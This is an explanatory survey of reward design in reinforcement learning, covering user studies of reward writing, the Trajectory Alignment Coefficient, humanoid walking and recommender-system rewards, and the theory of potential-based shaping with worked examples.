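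All but one of the participants (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone. Participants tried about four rewards each. To check each final reward, the researchers computed the best policy under it and compared that policy's task metric with that of the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1]. By this test, 83% of the rewards were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were valid when they were in opposite corners.

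Participants may rarely have seen the harder layouts, which put the food and water in opposite corners. The layout changed each time someone trained a new agent, and only four of the 12 possible layouts were of this kind. Someone who trained three agents, the required minimum, had about a 30% chance of never seeing one.

The researchers also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. They judged that 15 (68%) had overfitted, because each had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with DDQN, PPO or A2C. One participant, P20, discarded a reward that gave about 28 fed steps per run with DDQN and submitted one that gave 0.2. The numbers in the final reward were roughly a hundred times larger, which may have disrupted training because DDQN's settings suited small rewards.

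This is weaker evidence of overfitting than the computer experiments. "Clearly better" meant a difference of at least 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 runs, or an average of four steps per 200-step run. With about three discarded rewards and three algorithms, each participant had around nine chances to cross that threshold. The test also did not take into account the algorithm and settings the participant had chosen, so it can't distinguish a reward that suited those choices too closely from one that was a poor choice in general. Booth (2024), in *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, summarises the finding as experts writing rewards with respect to the algorithm. That may be true, but there is stronger evidence that they write invalid rewards.

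### Why one participant's agent would drink for ever

Participant P25 thought being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it a reward of 1, while being both was worst and got −1. P25 also considered thirst worse than hunger, so being only hungry got 0.3 and being only thirsty got −0.35. According to Booth and colleagues, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

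Adding up the rewards shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller grid. An agent that stays at the water and drinks at every step is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 a step. To eat, it must walk nine steps without becoming thirsty, which it has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of doing. It can then eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty and has to walk back.

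| Part of a successful trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking once and walking to the food | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Fed but newly thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1 | −9 |
| Whole trip | 29 | 0.09 | 2.65 |
| Drinking for the same time | 29 | 0.3 | 8.7 |

Even a successful trip earns less than a third of what the agent would get by staying at the water. On the other 61% of trips, the agent becomes thirsty before it can eat, turns back and loses 1 for every step home. Averaged over both kinds of trip, fetching food earns about −0.08 a step, or about −17 over a run of 200 steps, compared with 60 for drinking.

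Lowering the 0.3 to 0 wouldn't fix this reward, because the agent would then earn nothing for drinking but about −0.2 a step for fetching food. The agent has to be both hungry and thirsty at some point after every meal, even though that may well be the worst condition.

The same sums show how a reward can be valid in one layout and invalid in another. Participant P23 submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0].

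| Distance between food and water | Fetching food, reward per step | Drinking, reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| 9 steps | 0.39 | 0.5 |

During the session, P23 said it was a mistake to reward the agent for being hungry but not thirsty, especially while penalizing it for being both hungry and thirsty, because the agent would collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food. The submitted reward has both features, so P23 either realized this too late or underestimated how much the distance mattered.

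Most participants (83%) set their rewards by judging how good each condition was, as P25 did. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up or that the agent might spend more time in some conditions than in others. The researchers concluded that judging conditions this way was the main cause of the invalid rewards. They noted that earlier work had found the same habit in non-experts who trained agents by giving them feedback.

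### Whether the result applies to other people and tasks

The study covered one toy task, and 29 of its 30 participants were students who had an hour to work on it. Professional engineers might catch these errors, given more time and colleagues to check their work, but they usually have more than four numbers to set and seldom have an exact metric to check against.

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) found in *Goals vs. Rewards* that people without AI expertise can write rewards better than researchers tend to assume. Participants watched a video of a robot or a self-driving car doing a task, then wrote either a goal or a table of rewards that would produce the same behaviour. In the main study, 15 people did this for three tasks each, and got 47% of the rewards right but only 18% of the goals. The goals were often wrong because they included things that were true only partway through the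 task, such as the robot holding a suitcase it later put down. In two follow-up studies, people did about equally well with both, but writing rewards took them nearly twice as long and they found it more demanding.

These results don't contradict the ones from Hungry Thirsty, because Rani and colleagues used deterministic tasks in which the agent couldn't get stuck in a loop. Scoring conditions one at a time does less harm in such tasks. P25's reward failed because the agent could collect 0.3 repeatedly by staying where it was.

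### Checking a reward before training on it

If designers tend to overlook returns, they could check them before training an agent. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) proposes a score for this, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC). Someone who knows the task compares examples of behaviour, and the designer ranks the same examples by their return under the reward function. When there are no ties, the TAC is the number of pairs on which the two agree minus the number on which they disagree, all divided by the total number of pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1.

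Suppose a reward function gives a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who arrives safely 90% of the time and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks this driver above the parked car. Most people would rather stay parked. The four options (the safe drive, the parked car, the crash and the risky driver) form six pairs, and the reward function's ranking matches people's preferences on the other five, so the TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the TAC, provided the examples in each pair have the same starting conditions.

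Muslimani and colleagues tested the TAC on Hungry Thirsty by asking 11 practitioners to choose the better of two reward functions. The functions were taken from the earlier study or were rescaled versions of those. Participants chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also had the TAC. The test favoured the TAC because the researchers used the task metric to produce the ranking, so it contained no human mistakes. Participants also only had to choose between rewards, which is easier than writing one.

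In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave eleven practitioners the harder job of setting eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. All eleven could see the returns their weights gave to pairs of example landings, and which landing in each pair an expert preferred. Six also saw the TAC. The researchers trained agents with the chosen weights only after the session, then measured how often the agents touched down on the landing pad.

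| Saw the TAC while tuning | TAC of final reward | Landings on the pad | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| No | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| No | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| No | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| No | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| Yes | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| Yes | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| Yes | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| Yes | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| Yes | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| Yes | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |

The average success rate was 63% with the TAC and 20% without it. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04 on a one-sided test), but the groups were so small that one person could change the result. One participant's reward produced all the successful landings in the group without the TAC.

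A low TAC did identify some serious mistakes. Of the three rewards that scored below 0.5, two rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad, and the third rewarded it for crashing. But a higher score did not guarantee success. Agents trained on a reward with a TAC of 0.68 never landed on the pad, while those trained on one with a TAC of 0.62 always did.

One participant rewarded only a safe landing and left the other seven weights at zero. This reward had a TAC of 0.73, but agents trained on it landed on the pad only 17% of the time. The reward may have been too sparse to learn from, or the agents may have landed safely somewhere else. The TAC can help with landings off the pad if the examples include them, but it can't detect that a reward is too sparse, because it doesn't measure how hard a reward is to learn from.

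The TAC improved the quality of the rewards more than it reduced the amount of tuning. Participants who saw it averaged 44 revisions, compared with 50 for the others, though they rated the work about 30% less demanding. Checking a revision this way takes much less computation than training an agent, but someone has to supply the preferences. In this study, an expert did so by comparing 148 pairs of video clips.

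It isn't clear how many comparisons a designer needs. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 ranked examples, which make 66 pairs, closely matched those based on 1,200 examples. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of a racing game, reports that the TAC reliably predicted which agents the judge would prefer only once there were enough comparisons. Its main experiments collected at most 40, which was probably too few for the TAC to help much.

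### Asking about outcomes instead of watching agents

Designers could also use preferences to choose the weights in the first place. Shi and Knox propose asking a person to choose between pairs of invented outcomes, such as a faster trip with a rougher ride and a slower, smoother one. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining combinations of weights, so the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of reward terms. The method assumes that the person answers consistently and that the list of terms is complete.

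In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested a similar method on epidemic control, insulin treatment and highway driving. The invented outcomes differ from each other in at most two respects, which should make them easier to compare. The resulting rewards had higher TACs than rewards a language model wrote directly from a task description. However, the preferences came from a known reward function or a language model, so the tests don't show how well people would make these comparisons.

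Other researchers keep the trial and error but have language models do it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes a reward, trains an agent, studies the results and revises the reward. The researchers tested 30 changes to this procedure, including many of their own ideas, and only four clearly helped. Later revisions mostly adjusted the reward's weights and helped less and less.

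These systems also produced agents that scored well without behaving as intended. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own hand-written reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, and both had co-written the study. The fault lay partly in the benchmark, since simple scripts the researchers wrote to make the robot hop backwards or rock in place earned about as much reward as the trained policies.

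## Reports on reward tuning from robot control and recommender systems

Engineers who build walking robots usually set a dozen or more reward weights, and the resulting policy has to work on a real machine. In recommender systems, engineers have no exact metric to check a reward against, because they can't directly observe whether a viewer or listener is satisfied.

### The terms of a walking reward

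A humanoid robot's walking policy receives a commanded velocity, such as 1 metre per second forwards, and moves the joints to match it. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) lists all 14 terms of its baseline reward for a Unitree G1, a 33 kg robot with 29 powered joints.

| Purpose | What the term measures | Weight |
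|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | Match to the commanded speed and direction | +1 |
| Velocity tracking | Match to the commanded turning rate | +1 |
| Staying up | Not having fallen | +0.15 |
| Posture | Tilt of the body | −1 |
| Posture | Speed at which the body rolls or pitches | −0.05 |
| Posture | Waist and hip joints away from their default angles (two terms) | −1 each |
| Posture | Arm joints away from their default angles | −0.1 |
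| Contact | Any part except the ankles touching something | −1 |
| Smoothness | Change in the action since the last step | −0.05 |
| Smoothness | Joint speeds, squared | −0.001 |
| Smoothness | Joint accelerations, squared | −0.00000025 |
| Wear | Joints beyond their limits | −5 |
| Energy | Mechanical power of all the joints | −0.00002 |

Only a few of these terms describe what the designer wants from the robot. Most of the others encode beliefs about how a robot should walk, such as keeping its waist straight, so this reward mixes hints and aims, much as the driving rewards did. The size of a weight is a poor guide to a term's importance because the terms are in different units. The designers also doubled the penalties for jerky actions and for waist, hip and arm posture when the command is to stand still, which stops the robot from jittering.

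The velocity term equals e^(−error²/0.25), with the error in metres per second. It gives 1 for a perfect match, 0.37 for an error of 0.5 and 0.02 for an error of 1. If the robot is told to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second but stands still, it earns 0.02 for its speed, 1 for not turning and 0.15 for not falling, which is 54% of the maximum. At a commanded speed of 0.5 metres per second, standing still would earn 71%.

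An untrained legged robot that tries to take a step will probably fall and end the run, so it can easily learn to stand still instead. Choi and colleagues counter this by adding a reward early in training that the robot receives only for moving in the commanded direction.

### When two terms conflict

Walking takes energy, so the energy penalty conflicts with velocity tracking. The baseline policy uses about 147 watts of mechanical power at 1 metre per second, which reduces its reward by only 0.003 per step at the published weight. A designer who wanted the robot to use less energy might raise the weight. The table shows the speed that would then earn the most reward, counting only the velocity and energy terms and assuming the robot uses the same energy per metre at every speed.

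| Energy weight | Best speed when the command is 1 m/s |
|---|---|
| As published | 1.00 m/s |
| 100 times larger | 0.96 m/s |
| 300 times larger | 0.88 m/s |
| 400 times larger | 0 (standing still) |

As the penalty increases, the robot at first slows down only a little. Much further on, the best policy switches to not walking at all, as abruptly as the delivery robot's policy switched to shuttling. The other penalties on movement would make this switch happen earlier.

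Choi and colleagues tried to save energy without a strong permanent penalty. Early in training, they tilted the simulated gravity by up to 5 degrees, so that the robot walked as if downhill, and added temporary reward terms, including one against mechanical work. They then removed the tilt and the temporary terms and continued training with the ordinary reward. At 1 metre per second, the final policy used 9.7% less energy per metre than the baseline and tracked its commands about as well. The temporary reward terms without the tilt saved 5.9%, more than half of the gain.

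This avoided the conflict, but the schedule added settings of its own, including the starting angle, when to remove the tilt, and the weights of the temporary terms. Too large a tilt made both energy use and tracking worse. Potential-based terms are another option. Choi and colleagues credit them with making training somewhat less sensitive to reward design.

In the same experiments, rewarding the robot for moving like a person conflicted with making it walk at the commanded velocity. The researchers added a reward term, worth a tenth of the combined reward, that judged the robot's movement against 127 recorded clips of people walking. Energy use per metre fell by about 4%, but the average velocity error in tests covering several directions rose from 0.115 to 0.256 metres per second. The clips showed only forward walking, and the robot did especially badly when told to walk sideways. The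 conflict may not explain all of the increase in error, because this kind of reward is also known to make training unstable, and each condition had only three training runs.

### What replaces the missing terms

One way to reduce conflicts between reward terms is to use fewer of them. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, write that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, which makes them hard to tune. They use fewer than ten and add a term only when training needs it. Their terms cover the commanded velocity, the height of the swinging foot, the default pose, the angle and crossing of the feet, an upright torso, smooth actions and not falling. They include no separate term for energy, joint speed or joint acceleration.

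The number of pairs of reward terms that could conflict grows faster than the number of terms. Nine terms make 36 pairs, while twenty make 190. Testing each pair with a single 15-minute run would take nine hours for the nine-term reward and about 48 hours for the twenty-term reward.

The 15 minutes in the title is the time it takes to train a walking policy on one consumer graphics card, using thousands of simulated robots at once. Fast training shortens each round of reward tuning, though it doesn't make up for a missing reward term. It also helps with problems outside the reward, because engineers often find that a policy behaves differently on the real robot and have to correct the simulator and train again.

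Other parts of the training did some of what reward terms would otherwise have to do. A run ends as soon as anything except a foot touches the ground, so a robot that falls loses all later reward. The training also uses a mirror image of every experience, which encourages a symmetrical walk without a reward for symmetry. The penalties start small and grow as the robot stays up for longer, much as Knox and colleagues suggested for crash penalties in driving.

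Seo and colleagues also tuned the learning algorithm with some care, including the discount factor (0.97 for walking and 0.99 for copying recorded movements), the amount of exploration and the batch size. The short reward worked with three algorithms and two models of robot, which is decent evidence that it doesn't depend on one particular algorithm. But they didn't train the same robot on a long reward for comparison, so their work doesn't show how much the short reward contributed or how much tuning it saved.

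There is better evidence about motion references, which are recorded movements for the robot to copy. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniRetarget*, trained a G1 to carry boxes, climb platforms and crawl over slopes with five reward terms. Two reward the robot for keeping its body and any object it handles close to the reference. The other three penalize jerky actions, joints near their limits and collisions between parts of the body. The researchers took the weights from earlier work and didn't tune them. (The count is a little flattering, since the body term alone covers position, orientation and two kinds of velocity.)

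If software scales a person's movements down to fit a robot with different proportions, the robot's hands may end up inside the box it is carrying, or its feet may slide along the floor. According to Yang and colleagues, other teams compensated for such errors with extra reward terms for contact, slipping and time in the air, which were tedious to tune. *OmniRetarget* instead corrects the reference motion by searching for the robot pose that best preserves the distances between the body, the object and the ground, while forbidding overlaps, sliding feet and impossible joint angles.

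To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained policies with the same reward and settings on references from four methods.

| Method that made the references | Success with objects | Success on terrain |
|---|---|---|
| PHC | 71% | 53% |
| GMR | 51% | 79% |
| VideoMimic | 4% | 52% |
| OmniRetarget | 82% | 95% |

The reward was the same in every row, so the references caused the differences. On flat ground with no objects, a set of references from the robot's manufacturer and the new set both reached 100%. Clean references therefore seem to matter most when the robot has to touch things.

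The comparison slightly disadvantages the older methods, because a policy failed if it strayed too far from its reference, and no policy can follow a reference that puts a hand inside a box. In a related test, Yang and colleagues varied the objects without adapting the references, and they concede that more reward engineering could have helped. They didn't try it, so the experiment shows that good references make a short reward sufficient, but not how many extra reward terms would make up for bad references.

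One movement, a backflip off a wall, needed an exception even with good references. A human foot bends to keep its grip, but the robot's foot is rigid and has to meet the wall at a different angle. The researchers removed the reward for copying the foot's orientation and allowed larger errors before ending a run. The robot then completed all five attempts on real hardware.

A robot that has to stay close to a recorded movement has few chances to exploit its reward, since standing still or hopping in place would take it away from the recording. It also has little chance to find a better way to move. This approach needs recordings, and Ghansah, An and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, describe large sets of human motion data as scarce and expensive. They instead train a separate policy to generate reference movements, using a simplified model of the robot. That policy also learns by reinforcement,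 so it needs its own reward function.

### Why recommenders train on clicks

In a recommender system, the state is the information the system has about a user, the action is the item it shows, and the reward is a number calculated from the user's response. Clicks and watch time are convenient rewards because they arrive quickly and in large volumes. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, call clicks a strong baseline but warn that optimising for them too hard can promote clickbait.

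Watch time has a similar weakness. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than two million interactions for which users had also answered a survey. People who finished more of an item tended to rate it higher, but ratings varied widely among people who finished the same share.

Netflix ultimately wants members to keep subscribing, but Pan and colleagues at Netflix consider it impractical to train on retention alone. Members renew or cancel long after any particular recommendation and after seeing many others, so retention, like the final score in the bug-fixing run, is little help in identifying which recommendations were good.

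Designers therefore combine several quicker signals. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) gives examples of rewards for clicks, how far the user browses and how soon the user comes back. Each could be misleading; for example, a user who scrolls for a long time may be enjoying the items or may have found nothing worth opening, and the browsing reward is the same in both cases.

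### Predicting satisfaction from a few surveys

Asking users is the obvious alternative, but only about 2% of those Google surveyed on one large platform responded, so there was only one rating for every several thousand clicks and views. Christakopoulou and colleagues trained a network on those ratings to predict how likely a user was to be satisfied with an item. They then multiplied the ordinary engagement reward by a function of that prediction.

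Multiplying minutes watched by the chance of satisfaction worked better when the researchers also set the reward to zero whenever that chance was below 75%. Suppose one video would keep a user watching for ten minutes with a 70% chance of satisfaction, and another for five minutes with a 95% chance. Rewarding minutes alone gives the first video 10 and the second 5. Multiplying by the chance of satisfaction gives 7 and 4.75, so the first still scores higher. With the cutoff, the first earns nothing and the second still earns 4.75.

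They tested this on live users for more than a month, against a version trained on engagement alone.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Engagement predicted to be satisfying | +0.23% |
| Engagement predicted to be unsatisfying | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One-star and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The changes are small partly because the new reward trained only one of several components that propose items, and another model makes the final choice. The main measure is also a model's output, so the policy may have learned to exploit errors that this model shares with the satisfaction model used in training. Christakopoulou and colleagues come close to raising this concern when they suggest that one training loss worked better because it resembled the loss behind their live measure. The likes, dislikes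 and dismissals are more reassuring, because all three moved in the right direction and neither the reward nor the satisfaction network used them.

The researchers thought the engagement reward measured the wrong thing, so they replaced it with a better proxy in order to change the best policy. Classical shaping is meant to leave the best policy unchanged, so this isn't shaping in that sense, despite the paper's title.

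### An outcome that takes two months

*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a Spotify system that recommends podcasts to optimise listening over months. The paper reports that, in live tests, this substantially improved long-term results compared with optimising for the usual short-term proxies.

For podcasts that are new to the user, the system ranks each show by a product of two predictions, which Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, give as:

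score = P(user tries the show, if shown it) × expected days of listening in the next 60, if they try it

Multiplying the chance that a user tries a podcast by the number of days they would then listen gives the expected number of listening days from showing it. If 10% of users would try one show and listen on three days, it scores 0.3. If only 5% would try another but would listen on 12 days, it scores 0.6 and ranks higher, although a system trained on clicks would prefer the first. Designers don't have to decide how many clicks a return visit is worth, as they would with a weighted sum.

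The drawback was that the system could learn how well a show keeps its listeners only from people who had tried it at least 60 days earlier, so it gave every new show the same default value. Zhang and colleagues' model learns from older shows how the first days of listening relate to the 60-day total, and uses this to update its estimate for a new show daily as listening data comes in.

The first comparison used simulations built from Spotify's data. One method learned only from whether people came back the day after trying a show, another waited for the full 60 days of data, and a third updated daily. With a fixed set of shows, waiting eventually gave better results than the next-day signal. When the shows kept changing, as they do in practice, waiting did no better than the crude next-day signal, and the daily method had less than half the cumulative loss of either. However, without what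 it had learned from earlier shows, the daily method did about as badly as waiting.

A two-month live test then compared daily updates with waiting. Listening days and minutes over the next 60 days rose by more than 50% per display of a recently released show. Across all shows on the same part of the home page, listening days rose by 7% and minutes by more than 10%. Slightly fewer people tried a new show, so a team that judged the change by trials alone would have rejected it.

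Both groups had the same scoring formula, so these gains came from learning the reward sooner. The test therefore provides no evidence on whether 60 days of listening is a good proxy for satisfaction. The measures also count only listening that began with those recommendations, and some of that listening may have replaced listening to something else.

### Setting the weights

Most systems need weights. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes the common practice of ranking items by a weighted average of signals such as clicks, shares and viewing time. The paper treats the weights as actions, chosen for their effect on a long-term goal such as retention or growth.

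Pan and colleagues at Netflix describe a more manual process, which they call reward engineering. A designer forms a hypothesis about what satisfies members, writes a new proxy reward, trains a policy on it and runs an A/B test, in which randomly chosen members get the new policy and the rest keep the old one. Robot designers go through the same loop, but without testing on the public. If a signal such as finishing a series would take weeks to arrive, a separate model predicts it, so the designer can write a simple reward in terms of finishing and thumbs-up instead of a complicated one based on the first evening's viewing.

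Netflix's engineers often found that a better model did better on past data but no better, or even worse, in the live test. They attributed this to a proxy that didn't fully match long-term satisfaction. If they are right, the same problem that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found in their traffic experiments also occurs in a commercial system. Netflix's remedy is to adjust the proxy until the better model also improves the live results. That makes sense for a company that wants to use the model, but it also fits the reward to one learner, a problem Booth and colleagues warned about, so the next model may need another adjustment.

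*GenRec* (2026) describes a newer Netflix system, built on a language model, in which some of the reward weights serve the business as well as the viewer. Some reward models give more weight to viewing that tends to bring members back or leads them to explore the catalogue, while others adjust the balance between films, games, live events and podcasts. The combined score determines how strongly the system learns from each example. The engineers got further gains from full reinforcement learning in early trials but judged it too expensive for now.

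In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, the new system improved the company's core measure by a statistically significant 0.006%. The test compared two whole systems, so the reward's share of that improvement is unknown.

### What one more attempt costs

| Report | Cost of one trial |
|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | 15 minutes on one graphics card |
| Choi and colleagues | 369 million simulator steps, or 85 days of simulated time |
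| *GenRec* | Four weeks on 10% of traffic |
| Christakopoulou and colleagues | More than a month of live traffic |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two months of live traffic |

The full result takes about four months, longer than Spotify's figure, because somebody who tries a podcast on the last day of the test has another 60 days of listening to count. In that time, one graphics card running continuously could train more than 11,000 walking policies.

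Live tests also need many users, because the effects are small. If the standard deviation of satisfying engagement across users equals its average, a test needs roughly three million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.23%. Detecting a change half that size would take four times as many users.

A bad reward also harms different parties in the two fields. In a simulator, the robot falls over and the engineer starts again. Falls on real hardware can be expensive, but engineers can reject most bad policies before then. In a live test of a recommender, users get worse recommendations for as long as the test runs. Netflix has hundreds of millions of members, so 10% of its traffic is probably tens of millions of people. Offline checks can screen out some bad rewards, but Netflix has found that they often fail to predict the live result.

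Making trials easier to run doesn't necessarily reduce tuning, since engineers may run more of them. None of these reports includes the engineers' hours or a full count of the rewards they tried and abandoned. Shorter robot rewards plausibly save work, but the savings are unmeasured, as is the total harm to users from failed recommender tests. Companies presumably keep records of the failed tests, since each one ran on live traffic, but these reports mainly describe successful tests.

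## The theory of reward shaping that keeps the optimal policy

Extra rewards that speed up learning can also lead an agent away from the task. In 1999, Ng and colleagues proved that extra rewards of one mathematical form never change which policy is best, whatever the task.

### A bonus that makes shuttling pay

Klassen illustrates the problem with a chain of four states followed by a goal. The agent starts in state 1 and can move forward or back. Each step gives a reward of -1, except the step into the goal, which gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every forward step before the one into the goal.

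A forward step now gives a reward of 2, and a backward step still gives −1. Moving back and forth between states 1 and 2 therefore earns 2 − γ + 2γ² − γ³ + ⋯ = (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²). Going straight to the goal earns 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 100γ³.

| γ | Going to the goal | Shuttling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 103 | 51 |
| 0.999 | 106 | 501 |
| 1 | 106 | No limit |

At γ = 0.99, the best policy is still to go to the goal. The best policy changes to shuttling at a γ just above 0.995. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rode in circles because its reward function had the same flaw: it rewarded progress toward the goal but didn't penalize moving away.

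### Rewarding the change in potential

Ng and colleagues' remedy is to give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to reward the agent for changes in potential. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Klassen gives the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. If the goal's potential is 0 and γ is 0.99, the rewards are as follows.

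| Step | Task reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | −1 | 2.97 | 1.97 |
| 2 to 3 | −1 | 2.94 | 1.94 |
| 3 to 4 | −1 | 2.91 | 1.91 |
| 4 to goal | 100 | −9 | 91 |
| 2 back to 1 | −1 | −3 | −4 |

Each forward step still brings a bonus of almost 3, but shuttling back and forth no longer increases the return. Moving from state 1 to state 2 gives a shaping reward of 2.97. Moving back gives −3 one step later, which is −2.97 after discounting, so the loop's net shaping reward is exactly 0. Shuttling forever has a return of −100, the same as without shaping.

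The return from going to the goal is also unchanged at 94.06, because the three bonuses add 8.73 after discounting and the penalty of 9 on the last step subtracts the same amount.

### Why the best policy stays the same

The proof uses Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Q* satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

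Here R is the task reward, E averages over the possible next states s′, and max picks the best next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and both add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward, R + F, so Q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. With discounting and bounded rewards, that equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ gives the optimal values in the shaped task. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

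The chain shows the shift.

| State | Potential | Best return, task reward only | Best return, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 94.06 | 94.06 |
| 2 | 3 | 96.02 | 93.02 |
| 3 | 6 | 98 | 92 |
| 4 | 9 | 100 | 91 |

Klassen adds that shaping shifts the values of every other policy by the same amount. A policy whose return is 2 below the best policy's is still 2 below it after shaping, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

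This removes one danger of reward tuning. An engineer can multiply a potential by any number without changing the best policy, whereas raising the delivery robot's halfway bonus from 1 to 2 stopped it from delivering. A badly chosen multiple can still slow learning down.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a shorter proof that adds up the shaping rewards over a whole run. The potential of each state along the way appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. After discounting, the two cancel, leaving only the ends of the run:

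shaped return = task return + γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

T is the number of steps. The agent doesn't choose its first state, so the last term is the same for every policy. If the run never ends, γᵀΦ(last state) shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The name "potential" comes from physics, where the difference in potential energy between two points doesn't depend on the path between them.

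### Why no other form is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which the course notes *4 Inverse RL* state precisely. If F is not potential-based, then for some transition probabilities and some task reward, no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal for the original task.

Even given the converse, other bonuses can be harmless in some tasks. The plain bonus of 3, for example, was harmless in the chain at γ = 0.99. But if the goal were worth 40 instead of 100, going there would earn about 45 with the bonus, less than the 51 for shuttling. A designer who uses such a bonus has to check it against the particular task, and again whenever the task reward, discount factor or environment changes.

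The idea behind the converse is that if F is not potential-based, two endless routes from the same state can yield different amounts of shaping reward. If a task reward favours the route with less shaping reward by a margin smaller than that difference, shaping reverses which route is better.

Designers usually know something about the environment, such as that a robot can't walk through walls. Jenner and colleagues prove that knowing which moves are impossible doesn't make other forms of shaping safe, provided that different actions might lead to each of the remaining next states. Full knowledge of the environment does help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, which include more than potential-based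 shaping. But designers rarely know the environment fully when a task calls for reinforcement learning.

### What makes a good potential

The ideal potential is V*(s), the best return available from state s. Shaping with this potential subtracts V*(s) from the best return in each state, leaving 0 everywhere. The best action then has an expected reward of 0, and every other action's expected reward is below 0 by the amount of return it loses, so an agent that maximized only its expected next reward would act optimally.

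In the chain, the ideal potentials are 94.06, 96.02, 98 and 100. With these potentials, every forward step earns 0, and stepping back from state 2 to state 1 earns −3.90. Parr (2024) points out in *Shaping* that value iteration, a planning method that repeatedly updates the estimated value of every state, would then finish in a single pass.

Knowing V* exactly would make training unnecessary, but a rough estimate can be easy to make. In one of Ng and colleagues' grid worlds, each step earns a reward of −1, and an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal therefore gets about 0.8 squares closer per step on average. The estimated number of steps left is the distance divided by 0.8, and the potential is the negative of that number. A square 18 moves from the goal has a potential of −22.5.

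In a harder version, the agent has to visit four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential is −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is a rough estimate of the length of the trip. If t is 40, the potential is −36 at the start and −28 after the first flag, so collecting that flag earns a bonus of 8. Unlike the boat-racing agent, which could hit the same targets repeatedly for reward, this agent can't collect the bonus again, because the state records which flags it already has.

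### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for some algorithms, a potential does exactly the same job as a good first guess. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

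Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward and α is the learning rate. Wiewiora compares two learners. One starts with a table of estimates and receives the shaping reward. The other starts with the same table, but with Φ(s) added to every estimate for state s, and receives no shaping reward.

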